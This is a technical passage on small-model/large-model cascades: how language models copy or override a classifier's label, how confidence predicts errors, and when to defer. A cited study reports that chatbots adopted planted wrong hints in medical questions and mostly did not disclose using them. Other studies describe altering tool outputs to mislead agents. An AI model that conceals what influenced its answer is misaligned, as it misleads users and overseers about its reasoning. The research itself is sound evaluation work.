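Kumaran and colleagues ran a version of this test. After Gemma had chosen between two latitudes, they told it that another model had given a particular answer and was right some percentage of the time, from 50% to 100%. The other model did not exist, so the stated accuracy was unrelated to the question. Gemma changed its answer more often when the stated accuracy was higher, which is good evidence that it used the number.

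However, Gemma did not use the advice's stated accuracy well. Advice that is right 50% of the time on a two-option question gives no information. Yet when such advice opposed Gemma's first answer and Gemma could not see that answer, it switched more than half the time unless its original confidence was above 0.77. Across all levels of stated accuracy, opposing advice changed Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have, while agreeing advice had close to the right effect.

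Another way to test for copying is to replace the classifier's label with a wrong one. In another experiment, Kumaran and colleagues asked the model which of two numbers was even, then altered the record of its first answer so that it was always wrong. The model changed this answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when they left its real answer in place. It was evidently using the question again and not just copying the recorded answer, although it kept an obviously wrong answer about a quarter of the time.

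Asking the large model whether the label influenced it can't replace these runs. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) put wrong hints into medical questions, and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini gave the hinted answer 74% to 85% of the time. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did.

If the large model returns a probability, the firm can also run an encompassing test, which fits a regression that predicts the true label from both models' outputs. A coefficient of zero for the large model would mean that it adds nothing to the classifier. *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026) applies this test to a language model that has seen a machine-learning prediction, and finds that the language model makes a small but statistically significant contribution.

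### How newer models treat a prediction they are given

The original SuperContext and SuperICL models are several generations old, but newer models also copy a great deal. In the closest recent experiment, *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) asked language models to sort scientific papers into 40 subjects and let them consult a classifier that uses the citations between papers. The classifier returned a label and a confidence. Qwen2.5-7B's final answers matched the classifier's labels 97.6% to 99.2% of the time, depending on how closely a paper's subject matched those of the papers it was linked to.

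Qwen's accuracy had to be within 2.4 points of the classifier's under the bound, and it was within about one point. Without the tool, Qwen was right on 16% to 42% of the papers, compared with 30% to 71% for the classifier, so copying improved its accuracy a lot. But in 83% of cases Qwen requested only the label and didn't check a second available score that flagged likely classifier errors.

Copying increased with model size up to a point, from 60% agreement with the classifier for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen to 97% for the 3-billion-parameter one. Two other models of about 7 billion parameters, Mistral and OLMo, agreed with the classifier on only 53% and 60% of the papers. They were right on 32% and 36%, while the classifier was right on 49% of the same papers, so a low agreement rate can mean that a model overrides too much.

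Bad information can mislead larger current models too. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered the output of tools such as web search to include plausible wrong answers. Across 14 models, the wrong answer from a search appeared in 68.0% of final answers, and in 56.4% even on questions that the models answered correctly without the tool. The paper calls the second figure the override rate, meaning that the tool's answer replaces the model's. For four frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, this rate was between 33% and 40%.

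Search results are more persuasive than a bare label, and a model has good reason to trust them over its memory when facts change. The paper's test of stated reliability is more relevant to a classifier's confidence. When Yang, Song and colleagues attached a reliability of 0.10 to the altered search results, six models adopted the wrong answer 71.5% of the time, compared with 73.7% at 0.95. Using the words "low" and "high" instead made slightly more difference (70.3% and 74.9%).

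This conflicts with Gemma's strong response to stated accuracy, perhaps because the tasks differed. Kumaran and colleagues explained in their prompt that 70% accuracy meant a 70% chance that the advice was right, and Gemma had no other evidence besides its own knowledge. In the search test, the number came with passages that all supported the wrong answer. A classifier's label with "0.62" beside it is closer to the first case, but the firm can't assume that its large model will interpret the number correctly without an explanation or examples.

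Presentation can also matter more than content. Six models used a wrong result from a code-running tool 40.2% of the time when they had called the tool themselves, but only 1.8% of the time when the same output came from the user. The source made little difference for search results. If the firm plans to offer its classifier as a tool, it should test the classifier that way and not rely on results from tests that put the classifier's label in the prompt.

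The direction of the label may also matter. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, gave language models computer code to check for security flaws, along with notes from a program that analyses code automatically. Some notes falsely said that a safety check was present, and others falsely said that one was missing. Compared with true notes about the same code, the false assurances lowered detection of real flaws by up to 19 points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, apparently because the models looked for the check that was reported missing and found it. A firm should therefore count overrides separately for each label, because its large model might examine a "negative" carefully but accept any "positive".

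Liu and Gao found no instruction in the main prompt that reliably solved the problem. They got better results by having the model check each note against the code in a separate call and then showing it which notes had failed. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. A second model gained about half as much, which was not statistically significant.

### When an override pays

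Letting the large model override the small one is worthwhile if the large model is more likely to be right on the items where they disagree. Their accuracy on the other items doesn't matter. With two labels, exactly one model is right whenever they disagree, so overriding is worthwhile if the large model is right on more than half of those items.

The firm can collect the large model's label in the alone condition and decide in software which label to keep, instead of leaving the decision to the large model. Because there are only two possible labels, the model that is more accurate in a confidence bin is also right on most of the disagreements in that bin. In the running example, the large model alone is more accurate than the classifier in all five bins, so the firm should always use its label. This gives an accuracy of 83.5%, compared with 78.1% when the firm shows the large model the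 classifier's label and uses the large model's answer. The imaginary model in the first section was worse than the classifier on difficult reviews, so with that model the firm should keep the classifier's label when the classifier's confidence is low.

With three or more labels, both models can be wrong, so overriding can help even when fewer than half of the overrides are right. In SuperContext, ChatGPT overrode ELECTRA-large on 66 MNLI items and was right on 28 of them. The reported scores imply that ELECTRA-large had been right on about 32 of these items and that neither model was right on the other 6, so the overrides did slightly more harm than good. If ELECTRA-large had been right on only 20, the same 42% success rate would have improved accuracy.

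Only the disagreements count as evidence for this rule, so the effective sample is often small. The counts and intervals below come from the published override rates.

| Large model and task | Overrides | Right | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, sentiment (SuperContext) | 97 | 71.1% | ±9 points |
| ChatGPT, QNLI (SuperContext) | 433 | 50.8% | ±5 points |
| GPT-3.5, MRPC (SuperICL) | 51 | 64.7% | ±13 points |
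| GPT-3.5, SST-2 (SuperICL) | 2 | 100% | Too few to say |

ChatGPT's overrides clearly helped on sentiment. It made far more overrides on QNLI, but they were no better than chance. The MRPC result is only just distinguishable from chance. When Xu and colleagues replaced RoBERTa with a stronger small model, DeBERTa, GPT-3.5's gain on MRPC shrank from 2.9 points to 0.5.

A large model can override a small model's answers too rarely or too often. Xu and colleagues tested SuperICL on ANLI, a set of inference questions that people wrote to fool language models. RoBERTa was right on 30.8% of them and GPT-3.5 alone on 54.7%, but GPT-3.5 scored only 47.4% after seeing RoBERTa's answers, so it had overridden too few of them. On inference questions in Urdu, GPT-3.5 overrode too many. The small model was right on 63.6%, GPT-3.5 alone on 51.2%, and GPT-3.5 with the small model's answers on 57.9%.

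When one kind of mistake is more serious than another, the rule has to give it more weight. In *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?*, Datta and Prahallad (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 the records of 2,000 credit-card clients and asked it to predict who would default. Adding the prediction of a random forest, a conventional classifier, raised the AUROC of Claude's confidence from 0.72 to 0.78, close to the forest's own 0.79. Claude also identified 49% of the defaulters, compared with 37% for the forest.

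Datta and Prahallad recommend the combination for this reason. But judging by their figures, Claude caught about 52 more defaulters than the forest and raised about 87 more false alarms, which lowers accuracy from 82% to about 80%. Overriding the forest is worthwhile only if missing a defaulter costs at least 1.7 times as much as a false alarm. Even then, the firm might not need Claude. After Datta and Prahallad balanced the forest's training data by repeating the defaulters, the forest alone found 56% of defaulters in a larger test set that included the same clients. Its F1 score, which combines the share of defaulters found with the share of warnings that are correct, was 0.537, slightly above the combination's 0.524.

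## How well the prediction works when the large model answers alone

When the large model answers alone, published tests usually find that an ordinary small model's confidence predicts the large model's mistakes better than chance, but only weakly. For example, Llama 2's confidence predicted whether GPT-4's answers were right with an AUROC of 0.657. The classifier in the running example reaches 0.728, but a real firm shouldn't count on doing that well. The AUROC rises, sometimes to nearly 0.9, when the small model learns from large models' past results or reads the answer before scoring it.

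### Why use another model's score?

Confidence in an answer would naturally come from the model that wrote it, but according to Zhao and colleagues, frontier models' chat interfaces still hid token probabilities in October 2026. Access can vary by model and change with new releases, so the firm should check the documentation for the exact model it uses.

Without probabilities, the firm could sample several answers from the large model and check whether they agree, but this works poorly when the model nearly always gives the same answer. Zhao and colleagues tested two closed frontier models as software agents, and 94% to 96% of their repeated calls were identical. Agreement among five samples predicted these agents' mistakes with an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.62. It worked better (0.76 to 0.81) for two open models whose answers varied more.

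The firm could also ask the large model to state its confidence, but the numbers are coarse. On twelve sets of questions, Shrivastava and colleagues found only 8 distinct values among GPT-4's stated confidences, compared with 1,456 among Llama 2's answer probabilities. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Pawitan and Holmes, 2024) found that models strongly overstated their confidence and that token probabilities only partly explained the stated numbers.

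A stated number can therefore lose information that the same model's probabilities contain. Zhao and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-32B, which judged whether an agent's proposed action was correct. Using the same prompt content, they compared its stated confidence from 0 to 100 with the probability it gave to the answer "yes". Using the probability raised the AUROC by 0.09 to 0.18 on five of six data sets, and by 0.02 on the other. Shrivastava and colleagues found a similar difference when Llama 2 judged its own answers (0.738 for probabilities, 0.548 for stated confidence).

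This is why a weaker model can help predict whether a stronger one will be right. The firm can read the weaker model's probabilities directly. However, *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* warns that common post-training methods can severely weaken the link between an answer's probability and its correctness.

### Borrowing a weaker model's confidence

Shrivastava and colleagues ran the best-known test of this idea in 2023. GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 answered the same multiple-choice questions separately. The researchers used Llama 2's probability for its own answer as the confidence for GPT-4's answer, because GPT-4's interface did not show its probabilities. The questions came from twelve sets covering subjects such as law, medicine, economics and common sense, and the table averages the results over all twelve.

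| Confidence used for GPT-4's answers | Accuracy–coverage area | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 73.5% | 0.5 |
| GPT-4's stated confidence | 80.5% | 0.646 |
| Llama 2's probability | 82.1% | 0.657 |
| Stated confidence, with Llama 2 breaking ties | 83.0% | 0.692 |
| Weighted mixture of the two | 83.4% | 0.699 |

Llama 2's probability beat GPT-4's stated confidence only narrowly. Its area was larger by 0.016 and its AUROC was higher by 0.011, or by 0.007 using the 0.650 that the paper reports elsewhere for stated confidence. Llama 2's probability had the larger area on nine of the twelve sets and the higher AUROC on eight. The two measures disagreed on medical exam questions, where its area was slightly larger (0.844 against 0.841) but its AUROC was lower (0.666 against 0.716). The result is impressive mainly because Llama 2 answered only 58.8% of the questions correctly, while GPT-4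 answered 73.5% correctly.

The mixture is more useful. It combines the two scores as

mixture = (1 − α) × GPT-4's stated confidence + α × Llama 2's probability

The best value of α for GPT-4 was 0.4, but a value of 0.001 gave most of the benefit. Suppose GPT-4 states 0.9 for two answers, and Llama 2's probabilities on those questions are 0.95 and 0.40. With α at 0.001, the mixtures are 0.90005 and 0.89950, so the second answer ranks lower. An α this small almost never changes the order of answers unless GPT-4 gave them the same number. GPT-4 stated 0.9 for half its answers, so there were many ties for Llama 2's probabilities to break.

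A firm that can get a stated confidence from its large model could copy this method cheaply. Adding repeated samples from GPT-4 raised the area further, to 84.6%, and the AUROC to 0.741, but the sampling requires several calls to the expensive model per question.

The averages obscure a serious failure on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. Llama 2's probability was barely better than guessing at predicting GPT-4's mistakes there (about 0.54), although it predicted Llama 2's own mistakes well (0.745). GPT-4's stated confidence was a better predictor of GPT-4's mistakes, at 0.665. A firm that had tested Llama 2's confidence only against Llama 2's own mistakes would have missed the problem.

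The method also does not account for whether the two models chose the same option, so GPT-4's answer could receive a confidence of 0.9 that Llama 2 had given to a different one. Looking up the small model's probability for the large model's answer avoids this, as it does with the firm's classifier.

### Training a predictor on the large model's record

A small model's confidence reflects its training on its own task, so it may not be the best predictor of another model's mistakes. If the firm has enough graded answers from the large model, it can train a predictor on those answers.

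Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Assessment of Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction in Large Language Models*, used only the questions to predict whether a stronger model would answer correctly. They gave each question to a small open model, which did not have to answer it, and took the question's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the question inside the model. They then trained a probe on the embeddings to make the prediction. The study covered fifteen small models, two stronger ones and six sets of questions.

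With embeddings from Llama3-8B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.834 on TriviaQA but only 0.643 on MMLU. Larger predictors were not reliably better. The probes were weaker on questions that needed a lot of reasoning, and they transferred poorly from one set of questions to another. Zhu and colleagues recommend them only for questions like those used in training, which seems right given these results.

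*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) helps explain the poor transfer. It compares two kinds of predictor trained on TriviaQA, one using question embeddings from a separate OpenAI model and the other using the internal activity of the model that would answer. On new TriviaQA questions, the predictors using the separate model's embeddings did slightly better.

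On other subjects, however, predictions from internal activity beat the best alternative by 5 to 18 AUROC points on matching cities to countries, 10 to 22 points on birth years and 28 to 39 points on simple arithmetic. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the outside predictor relied on features of the wording that happened to go with right answers in the training questions. In the firm's case, a predictor trained on hotel reviews could learn that complaints about parking are easy for the large model, which wouldn't help much with reviews of headphones. All the methods predicted success poorly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

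A predictor can do better if it also reads the large model's answer. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Qwen3-8B on the graded answers of eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Qwen3-8B received each question, the answer and the name of the model that wrote it, and learned to predict whether the answer was right.

On Llama3-70B's answers to MMLU questions, this predictor had an AUROC of 0.849, while Llama3-70B's own P(True) had only 0.584. P(True) had no training on past results, so this comparison favours the predictor. But the predictor also reached 0.877 on Qwen3-32B, whose answers it had never seen, about the same as the 0.876 reached by a version trained on Qwen3-32B's own record.

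The predictor transferred less well to new questions than to a new model. When Xiao and colleagues trained it on MMLU and tested it on TriviaQA, it ranked answers as well as one trained on TriviaQA (0.896 against 0.895), but its expected calibration error was 10.5 points instead of 2.3. Recalibrating it with 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced the error to 3.1 points.

*Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026) reports a similar pattern for detectors trained to find one model's errors. When tested on another model's answers to the same set of questions, the detectors found errors better than that model's own confidence did in 17 of 18 cases. When both the model and the questions changed, they no longer did better on average. An old predictor may therefore remain useful if the firm replaces its large model, but a new kind of text is a greater risk.

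### Scoring the large model's answer

Zhao and colleagues use a smaller open model to score an action that an agent proposes, such as a database query or a refund. Their method needs little or no training. The agent chooses its action before the small model scores it, so this still counts as answering alone. The method offers four scores, which they call readouts.

| Readout | What the small model computes | Errors it detects best |
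|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Probability of "yes" when asked whether the action is correct | Actions that are wrong as a whole |
| Teacher forcing | Log-probability of the exact values the agent entered | Wrong values |
| Request-PMI | The same log-probability, minus its value when the request is hidden | Values that the request doesn't support |
| Tool-choice competition | Whether it prefers the agent's function to similar ones | Wrong function |

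In an invented example, a customer asks for a refund on order 8841, and the agent enters that order number and "standard" as the refund type. The small model gives "standard" a probability of 0.60 with the request and 0.55 without it. The value is likely either way, so the request provides almost no support for it, and its request-PMI is log(0.60 ÷ 0.55) = 0.09. The order number has a probability of 0.50 with the request and 0.0001 without it, so its request-PMI is 8.5. If the agent had entered 8814 by mistake, the small model would probably have given that number a low probability even with the request.

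The small model was usually Qwen3-32B, which is small only compared with the agents. On 2,439 actions from five data sets, its verdict predicted correctness better than a frontier agent's stated confidence did, by an average of 0.022 AUROC (95% interval 0.002 to 0.043). Request-PMI had a much larger advantage, 0.07 to 0.28, over the stated confidence of three other agents on a set of function calls. The advantage was largest for the agents whose stated confidence predicted correctness at close to chance.

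Zhao and colleagues used a large open model as the scorer to get the paper's best-known figure, an AUROC of 0.825 on difficult programming problems, so that figure is not evidence for small models. The agent's stated confidence reached an AUROC of only 0.598 on the same 139 solutions, which shows that an outside model can judge code better than the agent that wrote it.

The small model also ties or loses in several cases. On database queries, Qwen3-32B's verdict scored 0.685, below the 0.715 scored by the agent's own stated confidence. The verdict was almost useless (0.517) when a request left out information that the action needed. Zhao and colleagues say the method doesn't work when the main error is failing to act, because there is then no action to score.

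Teacher forcing can even score wrong actions higher than right ones. For example, if most refunds are "standard", the small model may assign that value a higher probability than the unusual one a particular customer needs. Zhao and colleagues therefore use labelled examples to decide whether a high score should count for or against an action. When they didn't know where errors would occur, the safest choice was to average the ranks from the verdict and teacher forcing. Its AUROC was never more than 0.019 below that of the best readout, whereas the largest gap from always using one of the two was 0.165 to 0.180.

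Even a useful ranking may leave many errors. On one set of function calls, only 36.7% were correct. When only the half with the highest verdicts were accepted, 52.4% of the accepted calls were correct, which is still far too low for unsupervised refunds.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, score ordinary answers in a similar way. A second model reads the first model's answer and computes

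cross-model perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of the answer's tokens)

If the second model gives every token of the first model's answer a probability of 0.5, the score is 2. If it gives each token a probability of 0.05, the score is 20, which suggests an error. In one example, Llama-3-8B incorrectly answered that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and Qwen2.5-7B gave "1942" a low probability. On MMLU, the score had an average AUROC of 0.73 for detecting the first model's mistakes, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy.

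Using the second model's internal activity can work better still. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) trained a probe on a separate model's activity as it read source passages, a question and another model's response. The probe predicted whether the response contained anything the passages didn't support, with an AUROC of 0.879 to 0.894 depending on which model read the text. Asking the same models for a yes-or-no judgement and using the probability of "yes" gave an AUROC of only 0.418 to 0.728.

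These results pool responses from six models, some of which made unsupported statements far more often than others. The pooled AUROC may therefore partly reflect an ability to recognise which model wrote a response. The task also suits a small model unusually well, because the input contains all the evidence it needs. To check a trivia answer, a small model would have to know the fact already.

### Is shared difficulty the cause?

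When the small model scored only the question or its own answer, its confidence could predict whether the large model would be right only if the two models tended to find the same questions difficult. Shrivastava and colleagues, among others, measured this overlap by correlating the questions GPT-4 got right with those Llama 2 got right. The correlation was 0.39 for the 70-billion-parameter version and 0.19 for the 13-billion-parameter version.

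Given the models' average accuracies, a correlation of 0.39 implies that GPT-4 was right on about 88% of the questions that the larger Llama got right and 53% of those that Llama got wrong. For the smaller Llama, the figures are about 82% and 66%. If Shrivastava and colleagues pooled the twelve sets for this calculation, some of the correlation reflects differences in difficulty between subjects.

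*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) reports correlations of 0.40 to 0.52 between pairs drawn from four newer models. The questions came from an English test and a version of it in Indian languages. The models did worse on the Indian-language version, so differences between the tests may again explain part of the correlation.

The effect of such a correlation is easy to calculate. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the following formula for false claims that two models both accept, and it holds for any two sets of errors:

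share of items both get wrong = e₁e₂ + ρ × √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂))

Here e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. In the running example, the classifier is wrong on 22.5% of the reviews and the large model on 16.5%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 37 of the 1,000 reviews. With a correlation of 0.3, both would be wrong on about 84. The large model would then be wrong on 37% of the reviews that the classifier got wrong and on 10% of those the classifier got right.

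The firm can use the same idea to measure how much of the shared difficulty its confidence score captures. If the score captured all of it, the two models' errors would be unrelated within each confidence bin. Multiplying the two error rates in each bin by the number of cases there, then adding up the results, would give about 55 expected joint mistakes. If the firm counted 84, the other 29 would come from shared difficulty that the confidence score doesn't capture.

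A small model can be confidently wrong on questions that are also hard for the large model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. When they chose the same wrong answer, each model usually gave that answer consistently across repeated samples. There were too few questions to establish how common this is, but a confidence score does not flag such errors.

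Other research shows that models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. But this figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often models find the same questions difficult.

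Difficulty is only partly shared between models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, yet at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. *HyperBrowseComp* (2026) tested five models on questions that required web searches. Of the 179 questions that at least one model answered correctly, 49 were answered correctly by only one.

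Xiao and colleagues tested shared difficulty most directly, by training predictors that saw only the question and so couldn't gain anything by checking the answer. Predictors trained on the records of eight models were about 2 points more accurate than those trained only on the record of the model being predicted. Other models' records would not have helped if each model had found different questions difficult. But the gain was small, and letting the predictor see the chosen answer added another 7 points, so much of its success came from judging answers rather than recognising difficult questions.

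Xiao and colleagues argue that models have little special knowledge of their own correctness. When Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B each learned to predict from the question alone whether an answer would be right, their accuracies were 77.6% and 78.2%. This is weak evidence, because Llama answered 78.3% of the questions correctly, so predicting "right" for it every time would have done about as well. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' results also suggest that a model's internal activity contains information beyond how hard a question is for models in general, at least when the subject changes. That general difficulty may still be enough for a useful prediction on familiar questions.

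### Does the signal weaken as the gap grows?

A small model might be less informative about a large model that is far more capable. Part of this effect is simple arithmetic. Ro, Cui and Abbasi-Asl (2026), in *From the Zoo to the BULLPEN*, describe a group of methods based on item response theory, which gives each model an ability and each question a difficulty. In the simplest version,

chance of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

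Suppose half the questions have a difficulty of 0 and half have a difficulty of 2, and the small model's confidence separates the two groups perfectly. A large model with an ability of 3 gets 95% of the easy questions right and 73% of the hard ones. One with an ability of 6 gets 99.8% and 98.2%. The gap between the groups, and so the slope of the accuracy curve, falls from 22 points to less than 2, although the same questions are harder for both large models.

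The AUROC falls only slightly, from 0.71 to 0.69. Most of the stronger model's few mistakes are still on the hard questions. If the same questions were always hard for both models, a better large model would make the small model's confidence less important but not much worse at ranking answers.

Shrivastava and colleagues' results show a larger fall. The same Llama 2 model supplied the confidence in every row.

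| Model answering | Accuracy | AUROC of Llama 2's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 itself | 58.8% | 0.738 |
| GPT-3.5 | 58.1% | 0.708 |
| Claude-v1.3 | 65.5% | 0.671 |
| GPT-4 | 73.5% | 0.657 |

GPT-3.5 was no more accurate than Llama 2, so the first drop of 0.030 probably comes from using a different model. The further drop of 0.051 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 suggests that a stronger model's remaining mistakes depend less on what is hard for a weaker model. But this comparison includes only three large models, and they differ in more than ability.

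Some newer evidence is consistent with this. Pishehvar and colleagues' small model ranked its own mistakes much better than those of a model about twelve times its size. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) compared the failures of 12 models on common-sense questions. The five most similar pairs all came from a group of weaker open models, and Claude Opus 4.7 appeared in all five of the least similar pairs. The similarity score is the number of failures two models share divided by the total number of distinct failures across both, so it is also low when one model fails much less often than the other.

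Kim and colleagues found that models of similar size were more likely to share a wrong answer, which also suggests that a small model and a large one are less likely to. However, two models were more likely to share a wrong answer when either was more accurate, and most likely when both were. A growing gap in ability could therefore have opposing effects on how often they share wrong answers.

Gorbett and Jana found no relationship on MMLU between the gap in accuracy and the AUROC of cross-model perplexity (correlation 0.11, p = 0.72). This result provides little evidence about small models as predictors, because the scoring model was always at least as large as the one it scored.

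Training the predictor on past results seems to make the size gap between the models less important. Xiao and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter predictor had an AUROC of 0.890 for another model of about its own size, 0.865 for a 27-billion-parameter model and 0.849 for a 70-billion-parameter model. The decline is small, and AUROC didn't fall steadily with size, since it was 0.877 for the unfamiliar Qwen3-32B.

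The effect of the small model's size depends on how it produces the score. Zhao and colleagues compared scorers with 14 and 32 billion parameters. With teacher forcing, the two were within 0.015 AUROC of each other in all six comparisons. With the verdict, the larger scorer was significantly better in six of nine. Judging whether an action is right takes knowledge and reasoning, while computing a likelihood mainly requires access to the probabilities. Zhao and colleagues did not test any scorer with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so neither result covers the much smaller classifiers that many firms use.

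A firm that upgrades its large model should therefore measure the relationship again, which will be expensive if the new model is very accurate. In the second version of the item-response example, the large model is wrong on only 1% of questions. At that rate, the firm would need about 10,000 labelled reviews to observe 100 mistakes.

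## Deciding when to pass an item to the large model

The firm has to find the reviews where the large model's label would improve on the classifier's by enough to justify the price of a call. These are not always the reviews the classifier is least sure about.

### The optimal rule

Let *s* be the chance that the small model's answer to an item is right, and *l* the chance that the large model's answer would be right. The firm also needs the cost of a call in the same units as accuracy:

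c = price of a large-model call ÷ cost of a wrong answer

Keeping the small model's answer has an expected cost of 1 − s, the chance of a mistake. Deferral has an expected cost of 1 − l + c. The choice for one item doesn't affect the costs of any other, so the firm can minimise its total cost by choosing the cheaper option each time. This gives the rule from the first section, which Jitkrittum and colleagues prove to be optimal:

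defer if l − s > c

Suppose a wrong label costs the firm $1 and a call costs 5 cents, so *c* is 0.05. In the running example, the large model gains 10, 12, 10, 7 and 2 points in the five confidence bins, from lowest to highest. The firm should therefore defer the four lowest bins. This removes 51 wrong labels per 1,000 reviews and takes 550 calls, for a net saving of $23.50. Deferring everything would remove 60 wrong labels, but the calls would cost $50, so the firm would save only $10.

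A firm with a fixed budget for calls can pass items to the large model in order, from the largest *l* − *s* down, until the budget runs out, without having to estimate the cost of a mistake.

Jitkrittum and colleagues also show that the loss from each wrong decision is the difference between *l* − *s* and *c*, so errors do little harm when these two values are close. In practice, nobody knows *s* and *l* for a single review, so the firm has to estimate them from groups of similar reviews.

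### When the small model's confidence is enough

Most cascades rank items by the small model's confidence, which estimates only *s*. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that ranking by *s* matches the optimal rule at every deferral rate if it orders the items the same way as *s* − *l* does. The proof uses the true value of *s*, so for the result to apply to these cascades, confidence must also order the items the same way as *s*.

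The condition holds if the large model is equally accurate on every item, because *l* is then a constant. It also holds if the large model's accuracy rises with the small model's, but more slowly. The gain from deferring then shrinks as confidence grows, so the least confident items are still the best ones to defer. If the large model's accuracy rises faster, the gain is largest on the most confident items, and the usual rule defers the wrong ones.

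In the running example, the classifier's accuracy rises by 6, 10, 12 and 14 points from each bin to the next, and the large model's by 8, 8, 9 and 9. The condition therefore fails only between the two lowest bins, where the gain rises from 10 points to 12. This has little effect on overall accuracy. If the firm could defer only 100 reviews, accuracy would be 78.5% if they came from the lowest bin and 78.7% if they came from the next.

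A deferral curve plots the system's accuracy against the share of items deferred, which shows how well a ranking works. The table gives points on the curves for the two large models from the earlier sections. It compares deferring the least confident reviews with deferring the same number at random.

| Reviews deferred | First large model | At random | Steadier large model | At random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
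| 0% | 77.5% | 77.5% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| 10% | 78.5% | 78.1% | 81.6% | 79.1% |
| 20% | 79.7% | 78.7% | 85.2% | 80.6% |
| 35% | 81.2% | 79.6% | 89.1% | 82.9% |
| 55% | 82.6% | 80.8% | 92.1% | 86.0% |
| 100% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 93.0% | 93.0% |

Deferring the three lowest-confidence bins, 35% of the reviews, beats random deferral by 1.6 points with the first large model and by 6.2 points with the steadier one. The gain is larger with the steadier model even though the same confidence scores predict the first model's mistakes much better (an AUROC of 0.728, against 0.543 for the steadier model).

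A score that tracks the large model's accuracy is useful for deciding which of its answers to withhold. The same property is a drawback when deciding which reviews to pass to it, because the large model tends to be wrong on the reviews where the classifier's confidence is low.

Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, turns this conflict into a formula. Averaged over all deferral rates, the accuracy advantage over random deferral is

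advantage = S(1 − S)(AUROC for the small model − 0.5) − L(1 − L)(AUROC for the large model − 0.5)

Here *S* and *L* are the two models' overall accuracies, and both AUROCs use the small model's confidence. For the first large model, this is 1.03 points (4.17 − 3.14), and for the steadier one it is 3.89 points (4.17 − 0.28). Improving the first AUROC helps only if the second doesn't rise with it.

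A confidence score can predict the small model's correctness much better than the large model's on one task and about equally well on another. Bouchard tested cascades built from eight language models, using a score based on the least certain token in the answer. On MMLU, the score's average AUROC was 0.788 for the small model's answers and 0.688 for the large model's, and deferring by the score beat random deferral by 2.2 points. On competition mathematics problems, the two AUROCs were almost equal (0.692 and 0.686), and the advantage was only 0.3 points.

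Bouchard also simulated scores that all had an AUROC of about 0.9 for the small model's answers. Some depended only on whether the small model was right, and others depended heavily on how many of the other models got the question wrong. On the mathematics problems, the second kind had a higher AUROC for the large model's answers (0.93, compared with 0.72), but its advantage over random deferral was −0.7 points, compared with 2.9 for the first kind. The second kind also did worse than random deferral on two of the other four tests. A score that is excellent at finding the small model's mistakes can therefore be worse than choosing at random.

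### Assuming the large model is equally accurate everywhere

A common shortcut is to use the large model's average accuracy for every item. *Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration* (2026) does this. When calls are free, its default is to keep the small model's answer if that model's calibrated confidence is at least as high as this average. The threshold is convenient because it can stay the same when the small model is replaced, provided the new one is also calibrated.

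In the running example, the large model is right on 83.5% of all the reviews. The table compares the gain this shortcut predicts in each bin with the true gain.

| Confidence bin | Predicted gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 28.5 points | 10 points |
| 0.6–0.7 | 18.5 points | 12 points |
| 0.7–0.8 | 8.5 points | 10 points |
| 0.8–0.9 | −1.5 points | 7 points |
| 0.9–1.0 | −12.5 points | 2 points |

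The predicted gain for the lowest bin is 83.5 − 55, or 28.5 points. This is much too high because the large model is right on only 60% of those reviews. The classifier's overconfidence offsets part of the error, since its confidence is 55% but it is right on only 50% of them. Recalibrating the classifier would make the prediction worse by raising it to 33.5 points.

These errors would make the firm defer too few items if calls were free and too many if they were expensive. With free calls, the shortcut would defer only the lowest three bins and reach 81.2% accuracy, although deferring everything would give 83.5%. With *c* at 0.15, it would still defer the two lowest bins, even though no bin has a gain of 15 points.

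The firm can avoid both problems by measuring the gain in each bin. It already has both models' answers to the labelled reviews, so this takes no extra calls.

### Specialist large models and noisy labels

If the large model is a specialist, the classifier's confidence alone isn't enough to estimate the gain from deferring an item. Suppose the firm's large model has extra training on hotel reviews, and the classifier has low confidence on 100 hotel reviews and 100 electronics reviews. Suppose also that the classifier is right on 60% of each group, while the large model is right on 95% of the hotel reviews and 40% of the electronics reviews. Deferring only the hotel reviews would add 35 correct labels, compared with 15 for deferring all 200 reviews, and would cost half as much.

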